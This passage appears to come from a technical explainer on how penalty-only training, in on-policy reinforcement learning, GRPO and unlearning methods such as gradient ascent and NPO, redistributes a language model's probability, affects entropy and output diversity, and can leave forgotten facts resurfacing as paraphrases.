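In the bottom row of the table, with β = 0.001, the KL penalty pulls A's logit down by about 0.00012 per step, while the reward pushes it up by 0.0096, roughly eighty times as much. In principle, the KL penalty eventually brings A's probability back down, because the push from the reward fades as violations disappear, and the only policy that balances the two forces and still uses all four responses is the optimum from the previous section. But a run may stop long before A has fallen from 96% to 75%.

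### Penalising what the model hardly ever writes

An on-policy penalty applies only when the model actually produces F, which is why the factor p_F appears in every term of its average gradient. A fixed-example penalty usually lowers the logarithm of F's probability directly, and its gradient has no such factor:

for F: −(1 − p_F)

for each permitted response i: p_i

A fixed-example penalty pushes in the same direction as before, and with infinitely small steps it would follow the path in the table. Its speed differs because it lacks the factor p_F, so it pushes hardest when F's probability is already close to zero.

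Suppose two permitted responses, A and B, have 70% and 29% of the probability, and the forbidden response F has 1%. One gradient step of size 1 to lower F's log-probability raises A's logit by 0.70 and B's by 0.29, and lowers F's by 0.99. The new probabilities are about 78% for A, 21.5% for B and 0.2% for F. A gains more than 8 percentage points, but F has only 1 percentage point to lose and loses 0.8, so nearly all of A's gain comes from B. After three steps, A has 93% and B has 7%.

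An on-policy penalty in the same state would produce an average step a hundred times smaller, because the model gives F only once in a hundred samples. The probability of A would rise by about 0.1 points.

Ren calls this the *squeezing effect*, a name and analysis from joint work with Danica Sutherland. Intuitively, training can make an unlikely response less likely by lowering its own logit or by increasing Z, the denominator of the softmax. Raising the largest logit increases Z the most, because the exponential function is steepest there. As Z grows, every response whose own logit hasn't risen enough to compensate loses probability.

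Two of Ren's claims hold for any starting distribution. The penalised response always loses probability, and the most likely of the other responses always gains it. This is because each step multiplies every w by a factor, and a response gains probability only if its factor is larger than the average factor weighted by the current probabilities. The penalised response always has the smallest factor, and the most likely of the others always has the largest.

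Whether the responses in between gain or lose probability depends on how common F was. In the 60/30/6/4 example, the first on-policy step multiplies A's w by 1.20, B's by 1.04, C's by 1.02 and F's by 0.79. F's large share pulls the average factor down to 0.93, so all three permitted responses gain probability. In the 70/29/1 example, the factors are 2.01 for A, 1.34 for B and 0.37 for F. F is now too rare to affect the average much, and A pulls it up to 1.80, so B loses probability even though its logit has risen.

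The same comparison explains why penalties can raise or lower entropy. Penalising a dominant response flattens the distribution at first. In the 60/30/6/4 example, the first step raises entropy from 1.39 to 1.49 bits. Entropy keeps rising until A is about as likely as F, then falls as A becomes dominant. Penalising a rare response sharpens the distribution from the first step, and in the 70/29/1 example entropy drops from 0.94 to 0.77 bits. Penalising a model's most common mistakes and stopping early may therefore increase the variety of its responses, while repeatedly penalising texts it would almost never write may reduce it, even though both apply the same rule to the logits.

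*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same simplification, in which a penalty is ordinary training with a negative learning rate, and notes that several phenomena it predicts also appear when researchers fine-tune real language models. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, describe the problem in models that handle both images and text. Direct preference optimisation weakens its push as the preferred and rejected responses move apart, but they argue that it does so too slowly for rejected responses that are already fairly unlikely. To correct this, they multiply the rejected response's part of the loss by a weight that shrinks towards zero as the model's average log-probability per token falls. This restores something like the factor p_F, which an on-policy penalty already has.

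### What comparing responses within a group changes

Training on sampled responses estimates the gradient instead of computing it exactly, and the choice of estimator affects which responses a penalty makes more likely. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts a baseline, the group's average reward, from each response's reward to get an advantage, then divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

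If six of eight responses break the rule, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives those six an advantage of −0.58 each and the other two +1.73 each. Zhu and colleagues remark that this normalisation keeps the sign of each reward when the rewards are +1 and −1. When the rewards are −1 and 0, it turns every 0 in a mixed group into a positive number. The algorithm therefore reinforces whichever alternatives the model happened to sample, and it reinforces each one more strongly when the group contains fewer of them.

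Using the group average as a baseline also changes which alternatives are reinforced. Without a baseline, each sampled offender raises the logits of all permitted responses in proportion to their probabilities, whether or not the model sampled them. With the group average, the advantages add up to zero, so these indirect effects cancel exactly. In the four-response model, only the logits of sampled responses move. If the two compliant responses are both A, which happens 56% of the time, a step of size 1 raises A's logit by 0.43 and leaves those of B and C unchanged. If one is A and the other is B, both logits rise by 0.22, although A is five times as likely as B.

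The average step over many groups still points in the same direction as the exact gradient, because every permitted response has the same expected advantage. A therefore still tends to win. But individual steps are now partly random, which matters most for ties. Suppose forty permitted responses have 1% each and F has 60%. A group of eight typically contains about three of the forty, and only those three gain probability. They are then slightly more likely to appear in the next group and gain again, so the tie that exact gradients would preserve breaks at random.

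Sampling noise leaves one of the two constants intact. Jia and Ouyang (2026), in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse policy gradient in a setting where the noise at each moment is much larger than the signal. They prove that the sum of the logits still never changes, or equivalently, that the product of the w's stays constant. The differences between reciprocals are not guaranteed to stay constant. Jia and Ouyang also bound how much reward the algorithm loses on the way to the best option, but they assume that there is only one. Under a penalty-only reward, every permitted response is a best option, so the bound does not show which of them the model ends up with.

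Dividing by the standard deviation mainly affects the speed of training. When 1% of responses break the rule, the standard deviation in a large group is about 0.1, so the division makes the average update about ten times as large. Rad and colleagues calculate that, with a perfect checker, the share of bad responses after t steps falls in proportion to 1/t² with the division and 1/t without it. In the four-response model, the average path is the same either way, so a model that complies faster also reaches 96% for A sooner.

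If no response in a group breaks the rule, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. At a violation rate of 1%, this applies to 92% of groups of eight. The range of permitted responses therefore narrows very slowly once the model complies, but nothing raises the probabilities of B and C again. The update is also zero when *all* the responses break the rule. A model that violates a prohibition 95% of the time gets no signal from two thirds of its groups.

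At a violation rate of 1%, the remaining 8% of groups contain a violation, and these can have a strong effect. If one of the eight responses in a group is a violation, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. In the 70/29/1 example, those seven would typically be five A's and two B's. A step of size 1 then moves A from 70% to 73% and B from 29% to 26%. So squeezing can occur in on-policy training too, but only in groups that contain a violation, whereas a penalty on a stored text causes it at every pass.

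Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, consider this squeezing a root cause of the loss of variety in reinforcement learning for reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with GRPO and tested it every 100 steps on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its pass@128 did not rise steadily with training, whether they used 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 training questions. The result fits their explanation but doesn't show that it is the right one, because GRPO also rewards correct answers, and repeatedly reinforcing the same ones would narrow the model too.

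Ren's analysis suggests a more specific reason why squeezing could build up despite the cancellation within groups. The pushes cancel only where responses share the same preceding text. All eight responses share the prompt, so the pushes cancel at the first token, but after that the responses diverge. Suppose every response in the group that begins with "Great" continues with "question!" and receives a penalty. At the second token, these responses have only negative advantages, so nothing cancels the pushes. The update lowers the probability of "question!" and raises the other continuations in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely one, perhaps "idea!", gains most. The model becomes less likely to begin with "Great", but when it does, a close substitute for "question!" is more likely to follow.

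Ren tested whether such effects accumulate in a small model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens that predicts each token from the previous one. The training sequences were random, so the data favoured no token over another. Training only on sequences to imitate made the model's predictions flatter. When Ren added an equal number of sequences to avoid, with equal strength, the predictions became more peaked, although the most likely token sometimes changed during training. Ren sums this up as "positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite", because each example to imitate raises the probability of a different token, while penalties on many different tokens all push probability towards whichever token is already most likely.

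## Does training on penalties alone reduce diversity?

In theory, training on penalties alone can either increase or reduce diversity. Penalising a model's most common mistake initially spreads probability over more responses, while penalising a response the model rarely gives concentrates probability on fewer. Experiments with full-size language models have also found both effects, partly because researchers use "diversity" for different measurements.

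### What researchers measure

Researchers can measure diversity by comparing several answers to the same prompt or single answers to many different prompts. A chatbot with one fixed answer to each question shows no variety on the first test but plenty on the second. To compare answers, researchers count distinct word sequences, or they convert each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far apart the embeddings are. These two methods can give different results because a model can word the same idea in many ways.

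*Token entropy* is the entropy of the model's choice of the next token, averaged over all positions in its responses. It is easy to track during training because the model already computes the probability of each possible next token. But it rises with any kind of uncertainty, whether the model is choosing between two proofs, two synonyms or two mistakes.

Pass@k at large k measures variety only indirectly. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* that it also rises when a model simply becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 10% of the time and divides its right answers equally between two solutions, while another is right 60% of the time and always uses the same solution. In eight attempts, the first model has a 57% chance of finding a right answer and the second is almost certain to, although only the first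 has any variety. Counting distinct right answers also favours the second model, which averages 1.0 compared with 0.67 for the first.

d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore measure the chance that two correct answers use different solutions:

1 − Σ q_c²

Here q_c is the share of correct answers that use solution c. The measure is 0.5 for the first model and 0 for the second. Applied to permitted responses in the earlier 60/30/6/4 example, it is about 0.41 for both the reference and filtered models, but only 0.06 for the model trained by following the gradient until violations fell to 1%. Pass@10 is above 99% for all three, so it would not show this difference.

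### Post-training often narrows a model, but not through penalties alone

Early evidence came from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and then trains the language model to score well on it. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Two versions of LLaMA 7B, an early open model, each wrote 16 summaries per post for 500 Reddit posts. The RLHF version's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the supervised version's. The two versions differed much less in how alike their summaries of different posts were.

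Kirk and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty, and the RLHF model's outputs for each post became less varied and its performance fell. The formula for the best policy doesn't predict this, because a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied supervised one, so training may again have stopped somewhere other than the optimum.

More recent work finds that other training stages often reduce diversity more than reinforcement learning does. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) examines the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with a published checkpoint after every training stage. In the version trained to reason before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's semantic variety, averaged over 15 tasks. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removed another 4%, and the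 final reinforcement learning stage restored 4%. In the version trained to answer directly, the three stages removed 38%, 23% and 5%. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model kept 93% of its variety, even without a KL penalty.

These averages hide large differences between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the reinforcement learning stage alone removed 37% of the base model's variety in the direct-answer version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to a reward that concentrates probability on the dominant correct strategy.

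Part of the lost variety was among incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but just 38% on a set of programming problems. The models' wording could also become more varied while their ideas became more alike. On story writing, the reasoning version's score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its semantic variety fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

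d'Aliberti and colleagues avoid the question of wording by using problems for which a program can identify both whether an answer is correct and which solution it uses. One task is to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three reinforcement learning algorithms on five such tasks, and variety among correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On the Python task, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so on as few as 22.

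None of these results isolates the effect of penalties. RLHF uses graded rewards, DPO raises the probability of one response while lowering that of another, and GRPO does the same for right and wrong answers. Isolating the effect of penalties requires training only on the wrong answers.

### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu and colleagues tested this by training versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems. They sampled eight answers to each problem. One version learned only from its wrong answers, by making them less likely, and another learned only from its right answers, by making them more likely. For comparison, they trained another version on both with GRPO. They then tested each version with 256 attempts per problem on the MATH test set and on the 2025 AIME, a harder mathematics competition.

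| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, training on penalties alone raised pass@1 by 12.5 points, compared with 13.1 for GRPO, and did not lower pass@256. Training only on right answers raised pass@1 by nearly as much, but the resulting model did worse than the base model from four attempts upwards and could not solve some problems that the base model could solve given enough attempts. The AIME results show the same pattern but are weaker evidence because the competition has only 30 problems. The scores at 256 attempts correspond to 14 problems solved by the base model, 16 by the model trained only on wrong answers, and 13 by the model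 trained only on right answers.

Entropy on the test set followed the same pattern. It stayed close to the base model's level when Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong answers, and fell quickly when they trained only on right ones. With GRPO it fell gradually to a level between the two.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rewarding a right answer lowers the probability of everything else the model might have written, including other right answers. Penalising a wrong answer instead raises the probability of the alternatives, and the penalty stops once the model no longer makes the mistake. They conclude that penalties refine knowledge the model already has.

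A second experiment supports this view. Qwen3-4B can reason at length before answering, but Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. After training only on wrong answers, it scored 94.0% on MATH at pass@1, almost as high as the original model with reasoning switched on (94.5%). Training only on right answers brought no improvement.

In the earlier calculation, a penalty eventually gave nearly all the probability to one permitted response. One difference here is how far training went. About a quarter of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers on MATH were still wrong at the end. In the four-response example, entropy rose while violations fell from 60% to 40%, and most of the narrowing came later.

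Pass@256 also gives full credit to a model that always solves a problem the same way. The unchanged score of 96.9 therefore shows that the model could still solve as many problems as before, but not that it kept several solutions to each. The entropy curves suggest that it may have, but they don't distinguish variety among solutions from variety among wordings or mistakes.

### The same reward, with and without a push for right answers

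Zhu and colleagues trained their GRPO model with rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Because GRPO normalises rewards, rewards of 0 and −1 would have given exactly the same advantages. So in effect, the GRPO model also trained on a penalty-only reward, and its pass@256 on MATH fell below the base model's.

The wrong-answers-only runs had to skip this normalisation. Every reward in them was −1, so subtracting the average would have reduced them all to zero, leaving nothing to learn from. Right answers therefore had no direct effect on the update, whereas under GRPO they received a positive advantage. The GRPO runs also included a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), which the wrong-answers-only runs lacked. In theory, this penalty should have helped GRPO preserve variety.

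Other experiments also suggest that positive advantages cause much of the narrowing. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and identified tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of falling entropy. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the same feedback loop that breaks the tie between forty equally likely responses. They add that once a solution becomes rare, the model hardly ever samples it and so has little chance to relearn it.

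A developer whose reward only penalises a fault is therefore not necessarily training on penalties alone. One possible remedy is to reduce the weight of positive advantages, which Zhu and colleagues did with some success.

### Other base models gave worse results

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models and found that the benefits of training only on wrong answers were far from universal. They trained each model for 300 steps on right answers only, on wrong answers only, or on both with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

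Penalties alone improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Zhu and colleagues had used. But its pass@32 was only about as good as with DAPO, and training on only right or only wrong answers improved the training reward less than training on both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to reason by imitating a larger model, got worse when it trained on only one kind of answer. Its scores on new problems fell less with wrong answers alone than with right answers alone.

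The worst result came from Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that had not been post-trained. Under penalties alone, its reward fluctuated without steady progress, and its output eventually turned into garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that the penalties kept moving probability away from the model's likely tokens, which made irrelevant ones more common. When trained only on right answers, the model learned to guess the final answer without working it out.

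In their main illustration, with the DeepSeek model, Tang and colleagues confirmed that entropy falls quickly when training uses only right answers and stays higher when it uses only wrong ones. They also measured the share of short word sequences in the models' answers that had not appeared earlier in training. This share was highest with training on wrong answers only, which they interpret as the discovery of new reasoning paths. However, garbled text also contains new sequences, so a high share could reflect either new reasoning or a breakdown in the models' output.

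### Likely and unlikely mistakes

Tang and colleagues also tested how a penalty's effect depends on the token's probability. They multiplied the advantages of either the 20% most probable tokens or the 20% least probable tokens by either 5 or 0.2. Stronger penalties on high-probability tokens raised entropy, while stronger penalties on low-probability tokens lowered it, which agrees with the softmax calculation.

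YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, use a formula that estimates how a single update changes entropy. For an update that penalises token s, the direction of the change depends on the sign of

p_s · (log p_s + H) − Σ p_j² · (log p_j + H)

where H is the current entropy and the sum covers all tokens. Entropy rises if the result is positive and falls if it is negative. In the earlier example with probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, the formula gives +0.11 for the first option, −0.27 for the second and −0.14 for the third. Penalising the second option therefore lowers entropy even more than penalising the third, although the model gives it nearly a third of the time. What matters is whether the penalised option is ahead of its competitors, because otherwise most of its probability goes to the leader.

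On-policy training samples tokens in proportion to the probability the model gives them, so many of the tokens it penalises are the model's most likely ones. That may be why training on wrong answers usually keeps entropy up. *EntroPIC* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) goes further and states as a mathematical result that, with pass/fail rewards and an average advantage of zero, negative samples raise entropy and positive samples lower it. The negative figures for the second and third options show that this can't be true of every distribution. But the paper's experiments fit the narrower explanation, because leaving out the updates for high-probability tokens changed entropy much more than leaving out those for low-probability tokens.

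Jin and colleagues tested the effect of changing how far GRPO can push a token down. GRPO normally stops once the token's probability has fallen by 20% since the model sampled it. When they raised this limit to 28%, entropy collapsed more severely than in any of their other settings. With a 12% limit, entropy stayed higher than with the standard one. These runs also rewarded right answers, but only the limit on penalties changed, so the results show that pushing down tokens that have already become less likely makes a model's outputs less diverse.

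Sampling temperature has a similar effect. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so raising it makes unlikely tokens more common in the samples. *SCOPE-RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and added 64 answers sampled at a different temperature to each update. Wrong answers sampled at a high temperature made entropy fall faster than in ordinary GRPO, and right ones made it rise. The effects reversed at a low temperature.

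The theorem in *SCOPE-RL* covers only right answers, but the results for wrong answers fit the pattern that Tang and colleagues found. Sampling at a high temperature produces more mistakes that the model would otherwise rarely make, and penalising those makes its most likely outputs even more likely. The claim that "negative samples increase entropy" is therefore incomplete without the source of the samples.

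### Why penalties worked for some models and not others

One of several differences that could explain the results of Zhu and colleagues and of Tang and colleagues is how closely each group kept to on-policy training. Both groups sampled a batch of answers and then updated the model several times before sampling again. Zhu and colleagues split batches of 1,024 problems into parts of 256, for four updates per batch, while Tang and colleagues split batches of 512 into parts of 32, for sixteen. By the last update, the model is learning from answers that an earlier version generated, and it may already have become less likely to repeat the mistakes in them, so the penalty begins to resemble one on fixed examples.

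Jin and colleagues compared one, two and four updates per batch in ordinary GRPO. More updates amplified the existing trend in entropy, whether it was rising or falling. They also increased the reward on the training problems but lowered pass@64 on new ones. This is a reason not to treat the two sets of experiments as the same test, though it doesn't prove that sixteen updates caused the garbled output.

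A second difference is what the model falls back on when a penalty makes its first choice less likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen a lot of mathematical reasoning before this training, so its second choice was often a sensible step. The Qwen3-4B model that did well in Zhu and colleagues' experiments had already been post-trained. Qwen3-8B-Base had no post-training, and penalties gave it no example of what an answer should look like.

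Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the DeepSeek model was already good at mathematics and penalties alone still made it worse. One reason may be that a penalty applies to every token of a wrong answer, including the correct steps. *ResRL*, a 2026 method paper, raises this concern as a hypothesis about training in general, not as a diagnosis of the DeepSeek model. It proposes penalising only the part of a wrong answer's internal representation that right answers don't share. The problem could be worse for models that write long solutions, where dozens of good steps may come before one error.

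The difficulty of the training problems may matter too. Tang and colleagues, who describe MATH as a simple dataset, used a different one. When a model gets all eight attempts at a problem wrong, GRPO makes no update, but training on wrong answers without a baseline lowers the probability of all eight. These updates would cancel out over infinitely many samples, but with only eight they leave a random disturbance that moves probability from what the model wrote to what it didn't. A model that fails many of its problems receives many such disturbances and has no reinforced right answers to counteract them.

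The length of training also affects the outcome. Zhu and colleagues report that performance declined noticeably when they trained only on wrong answers for hundreds of steps, but not when they included right answers at a tenth of the usual weight. An on-policy penalty stops producing updates for a problem once the model consistently solves it, but this evidently didn't prevent the decline. A difficult dataset always contains problems that the model still gets wrong, and updates for those problems keep changing the parameters that it uses for all the others.

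Prohibiting a single phrase is more favourable here because a chatbot can learn to avoid "Great question!" almost completely, after which the penalties stop, whereas a mathematics model may never stop making mistakes. But no test of correctness can show whether the chatbot has settled on a plain answer or on "Good question!"

### High entropy without useful variety

Although low entropy can mean that a model has lost useful alternatives, high entropy isn't always good. Qwen3-8B-Base's output had high entropy when it turned into garbled characters, but the model was no more useful. In the temperature experiments, wrong answers sampled at a low temperature raised entropy, and the reward collapsed soon afterwards.

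YSS and colleagues found the same combination in training that used both right and wrong answers. They chose settings in which Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, two small open models, were prone to sudden failure. In all of them, entropy rose sharply as reward collapsed. When they used their formula to leave out the updates that would raise entropy most, training stayed stable for as long as they ran it. When they also left out the updates that would lower entropy most, the models collapsed sooner than with no filter. For Gemma3-4B on one set of mathematics problems, this happened after about 250 steps instead of about 500.

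This second test rules out the possibility that filtering helped only by reducing the total amount of training. If it had, removing more updates should not have made things worse. YSS and colleagues also note that a method from their earlier work improved stability by removing updates with negative advantages. Penalties can therefore contribute to two opposite failures, a slow loss of alternatives and a sudden loss of coherence.

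An intermediate level of entropy seems to work best. In the SCOPE-RL experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with ordinary GRPO averaged 51.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks. Adding a small direct bonus for entropy left the average almost unchanged at 51.7%, and a bonus five times as large reduced it to 47.2%. Wang, Li and colleagues held entropy at different levels with their own method and also found that performance was best at an intermediate level.

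Jin and colleagues found that entropy predicts the variety of a model's responses well but its performance poorly. The correlation between entropy and pass@64 during training was 0.59 on one set of mathematics problems and 0.13 on another. On a programming benchmark, the correlation between entropy and average accuracy was −0.89, so accuracy tended to rise as entropy fell. They also improved accuracy on the 2024 AIME while holding entropy near its original level, which shows that a model can become more accurate without becoming narrower.

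The choice between variety and quality becomes harder when answers are not simply right or wrong. *EAPO* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended medical questions with a graded reward, treating answers that scored below their group's average as negative samples and the rest as positive. As in mathematics, training on negative samples kept entropy higher and made responses longer. But on one test set, a language model scored the quality of the resulting reasoning at 0.54, compared with 0.78 after training on positive samples. On the other test set the scores were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.74.

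Zeng and colleagues conclude that negative samples improve diversity, partly because the answers scored higher on two automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer. Those measures compare each answer with the expected one, so they don't show how much the answers differ from each other. Zeng and colleagues also define negative samples as answers that score below the group's average, so there will be some to penalise however good the group is. When they gave negative samples five times the usual weight, the model reached its highest reward but fluctuated considerably late in training.

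The most direct test would be to count how many different correct solutions a model gives to the same problem after training only on its mistakes. Zhu and colleagues measured entropy and the number of problems solved, and Tang and colleagues added a count of new word sequences. All of these can stay high while one correct solution displaces the others. D'Aliberti and colleagues' measure would detect this, but they applied it to algorithms that also learn from correct answers.

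## Penalising fixed examples: paraphrases, opposite answers and gibberish

Developers use fixed-example penalties mainly for *unlearning*, making a trained model forget particular data, such as someone's private details or a copyrighted book. Ideally, the model then behaves as if its developer had trained it from scratch without that data. Retraining a large model for every deletion request costs too much, but researchers can do it in small experiments and use the retrained model to see where the probability should have gone, a reference that a developer who bans a phrase doesn't have.

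### Gradient ascent has no stopping point

Ordinary training raises the log-probability of example texts. *Gradient ascent*, the simplest unlearning method, does the reverse and minimises

L_GA = E[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

over the *forget set*, the texts that the model should forget. The logarithm of a probability has no lowest value, so this loss can always fall further. Cutting a text's probability from one in a million to one in a billion lowers the loss exactly as much as cutting it from 10% to 0.01%, although no user would notice the first change.

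The push on the text's logit doesn't fade either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, because of this, a simple classifier's distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors don't exist, a model can only know about them from the benchmark. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. With Llama-2-7B-chat, gradient ascent soon destroyed the model's general usefulness and left it writing gibberish. Its resemblance to a model retrained without the forgotten authors improved only briefly. In the 1% task, the resemblance peaked at the sixth step and then fell sharply. Stopping early would help, but the team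 found no pattern in when to stop.

### NPO slows the push but doesn't redirect it

Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), is the DPO loss with the preferred response left out:

L_NPO = (2/β) · E[ log( 1 + ( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )^β ) ]

As the text's probability falls towards zero, the loss approaches zero and can fall no further. Its gradient is the gradient of L_GA multiplied by a weight:

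W = 2 · π_θ^β / ( π_θ^β + π_ref^β )

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. In the earlier example with probabilities of 70%, 29% and 1%, one step of gradient ascent cut the forbidden response from 1% to 0.2%, and the next step would push just as hard. With NPO and β = 1, the next push would be about a third as strong. A smaller β makes the weight shrink more slowly, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. But whole answers lose probability quickly, so the weight can fall fast even when β is small. If every token in a 50-token answer becomes half as likely, the weight falls to 0.06 at β = 0.1.

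For a single text, W scales the whole gradient, so NPO moves the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but more slowly. With many texts, the weights differ, so the two methods move the model in different directions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that, in logistic regression, the distance from the starting model under NPO grows logarithmically with the number of steps rather than linearly. This makes a collapse much less likely, but NPO gives no more control than gradient ascent over which alternative gains the probability.

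The slower push helped a great deal on TOFU. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors produced a model that passed a statistical test of resemblance to the retrained model and kept most of its usefulness. That model's answers about the forgotten authors were fluent but wrong. Increasing the weight on the remaining authors at first improved the forgetting too, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that this extra training preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts.

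### The fact survives in other words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, examined what Llama 3.2 1B writes after being trained to forget 10% of the TOFU authors. After gradient ascent, the model answered a question about the professions of an author's parents by repeating the word "always" over and over. This answer scored 0.00 on all three standard measures of remembering, which counts as perfect forgetting.

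After NPO, the model was still fluent but had not forgotten the facts. When asked what language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, it had originally answered that she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original sentence had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and a measure of overlapping wording had fallen from 1.00 to 0.20. Both measures suggest success because the original sentence had nearly disappeared, even though the new answer gave the same language. Li, Wang and colleagues call this *spurious unlearning*.

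To find out where the probability had gone, they collected a range of answers from the original model and sorted them into the most likely 20%, the next 40% and the least likely 40%. A language model judged the most likely group to be closest in meaning to the answers targeted for forgetting. The researchers tracked the log-probability of each group during training. Under both methods, the most likely group at first became even more likely as the target answers became less likely. This increase lasted under NPO, but under gradient ascent it was later lost as the whole model broke down.

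This is the squeezing effect applied to whole sentences. A model's most likely alternatives to a sentence are usually paraphrases, so they gain probability when a penalty covers only the original wording. The comparison with retraining suggests that the English example is typical. Answers after NPO were nearly as close in meaning to the originals as the model's own most likely paraphrases were, and much closer than the retrained model's answers.

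### From the runner-up to random words

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the move from paraphrase to gibberish as a "probability seesaw" with two stages. Penalising the most likely token first raises the probability of the second most likely, which may reveal the same private detail. If training continues, that token is suppressed too, and the probability moves to random tokens. The evidence is the five most likely next tokens in several versions of Llama 2. The original model's second-ranked token ranked first after NPO, while random tokens ranked highest after gradient ascent. These models were trained separately, so the order of the stages is an inference, but it agrees with the curves that Li, Wang and colleagues recorded during single runs. In a Gemma model with one dominant token and no strong runner-up, the probability spread over random tokens without first moving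 to a paraphrase.

Softmax arithmetic explains the first stage better than the second. In the four-response model, repeated pushes put nearly all the probability on the runner-up and leave it there. But a forget set contains thousands of tokens, and the model uses the same parameters for all of them. The runner-up in one sentence is often a penalised word in another, and that penalty can undo its gain. A word that rarely occurs in the forget set avoids these losses and can gain probability in every sentence, which may be how "always" came to fill an entire answer. Shared parameters had a similar effect in the multiplication experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen.

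The choice of loss alone doesn't determine how fluent the answers remain. Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate the fluency of answers about forgotten private data from 1 to 5. The original model scored 4.90. NPO scored 1.12 when combined with ordinary training on the data to keep, but 4.65 when combined with a KL penalty on that data. The more fluent version also had a lower forgetting rate, 82% compared with 99%. On TOFU, the first combination again produced near-gibberish, although Zhang, Lin and colleagues had obtained fluent answers from it with the same base model. The two groups may have trained with different intensity.

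Even a model that writes gibberish may still contain the fact. When Xu and colleagues stored the parameters in a coarser number format, the forgetting rate fell by 9.7% after gradient ascent and by 18.2% after NPO. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a more direct test. Given the standard opening of the answer, the model added the forgotten name about 90% of the time, although it could hardly produce the opening by itself any more. Unlearning had mostly suppressed the sentence pattern, probably because a forget set penalises the same pattern in many texts but each name in only a few. In a survey of the field, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude more generally that gradient ascent adds new training that leaves the model's internal representations largely intact, rather than undoing the original training.

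Xu and colleagues' method, also called ReLearn, uses no penalties. A larger model writes vague but relevant replacement answers, for instance that fans can reach an author "through conventional electronic communication channels", and the smaller model trains on those. In the test on private data, ReLearn's fluency was 4.94 and its forgetting rate was 88%. It retained 74% of the knowledge it was meant to keep, compared with 45% for the version of NPO that forgot 99%. However, the developer has to decide what the model should say instead, which a penalty doesn't require.

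### Penalising the likely paraphrases too

Li, Wang and colleagues extend the penalty to the answers that would otherwise become more likely. One version of their method spreads each token's penalty over the model's most likely tokens at that position. The other samples whole answers that the model gives with high confidence and adds them to the forget set. With either version, the probabilities of the target answers and their likely alternatives fell steadily together.

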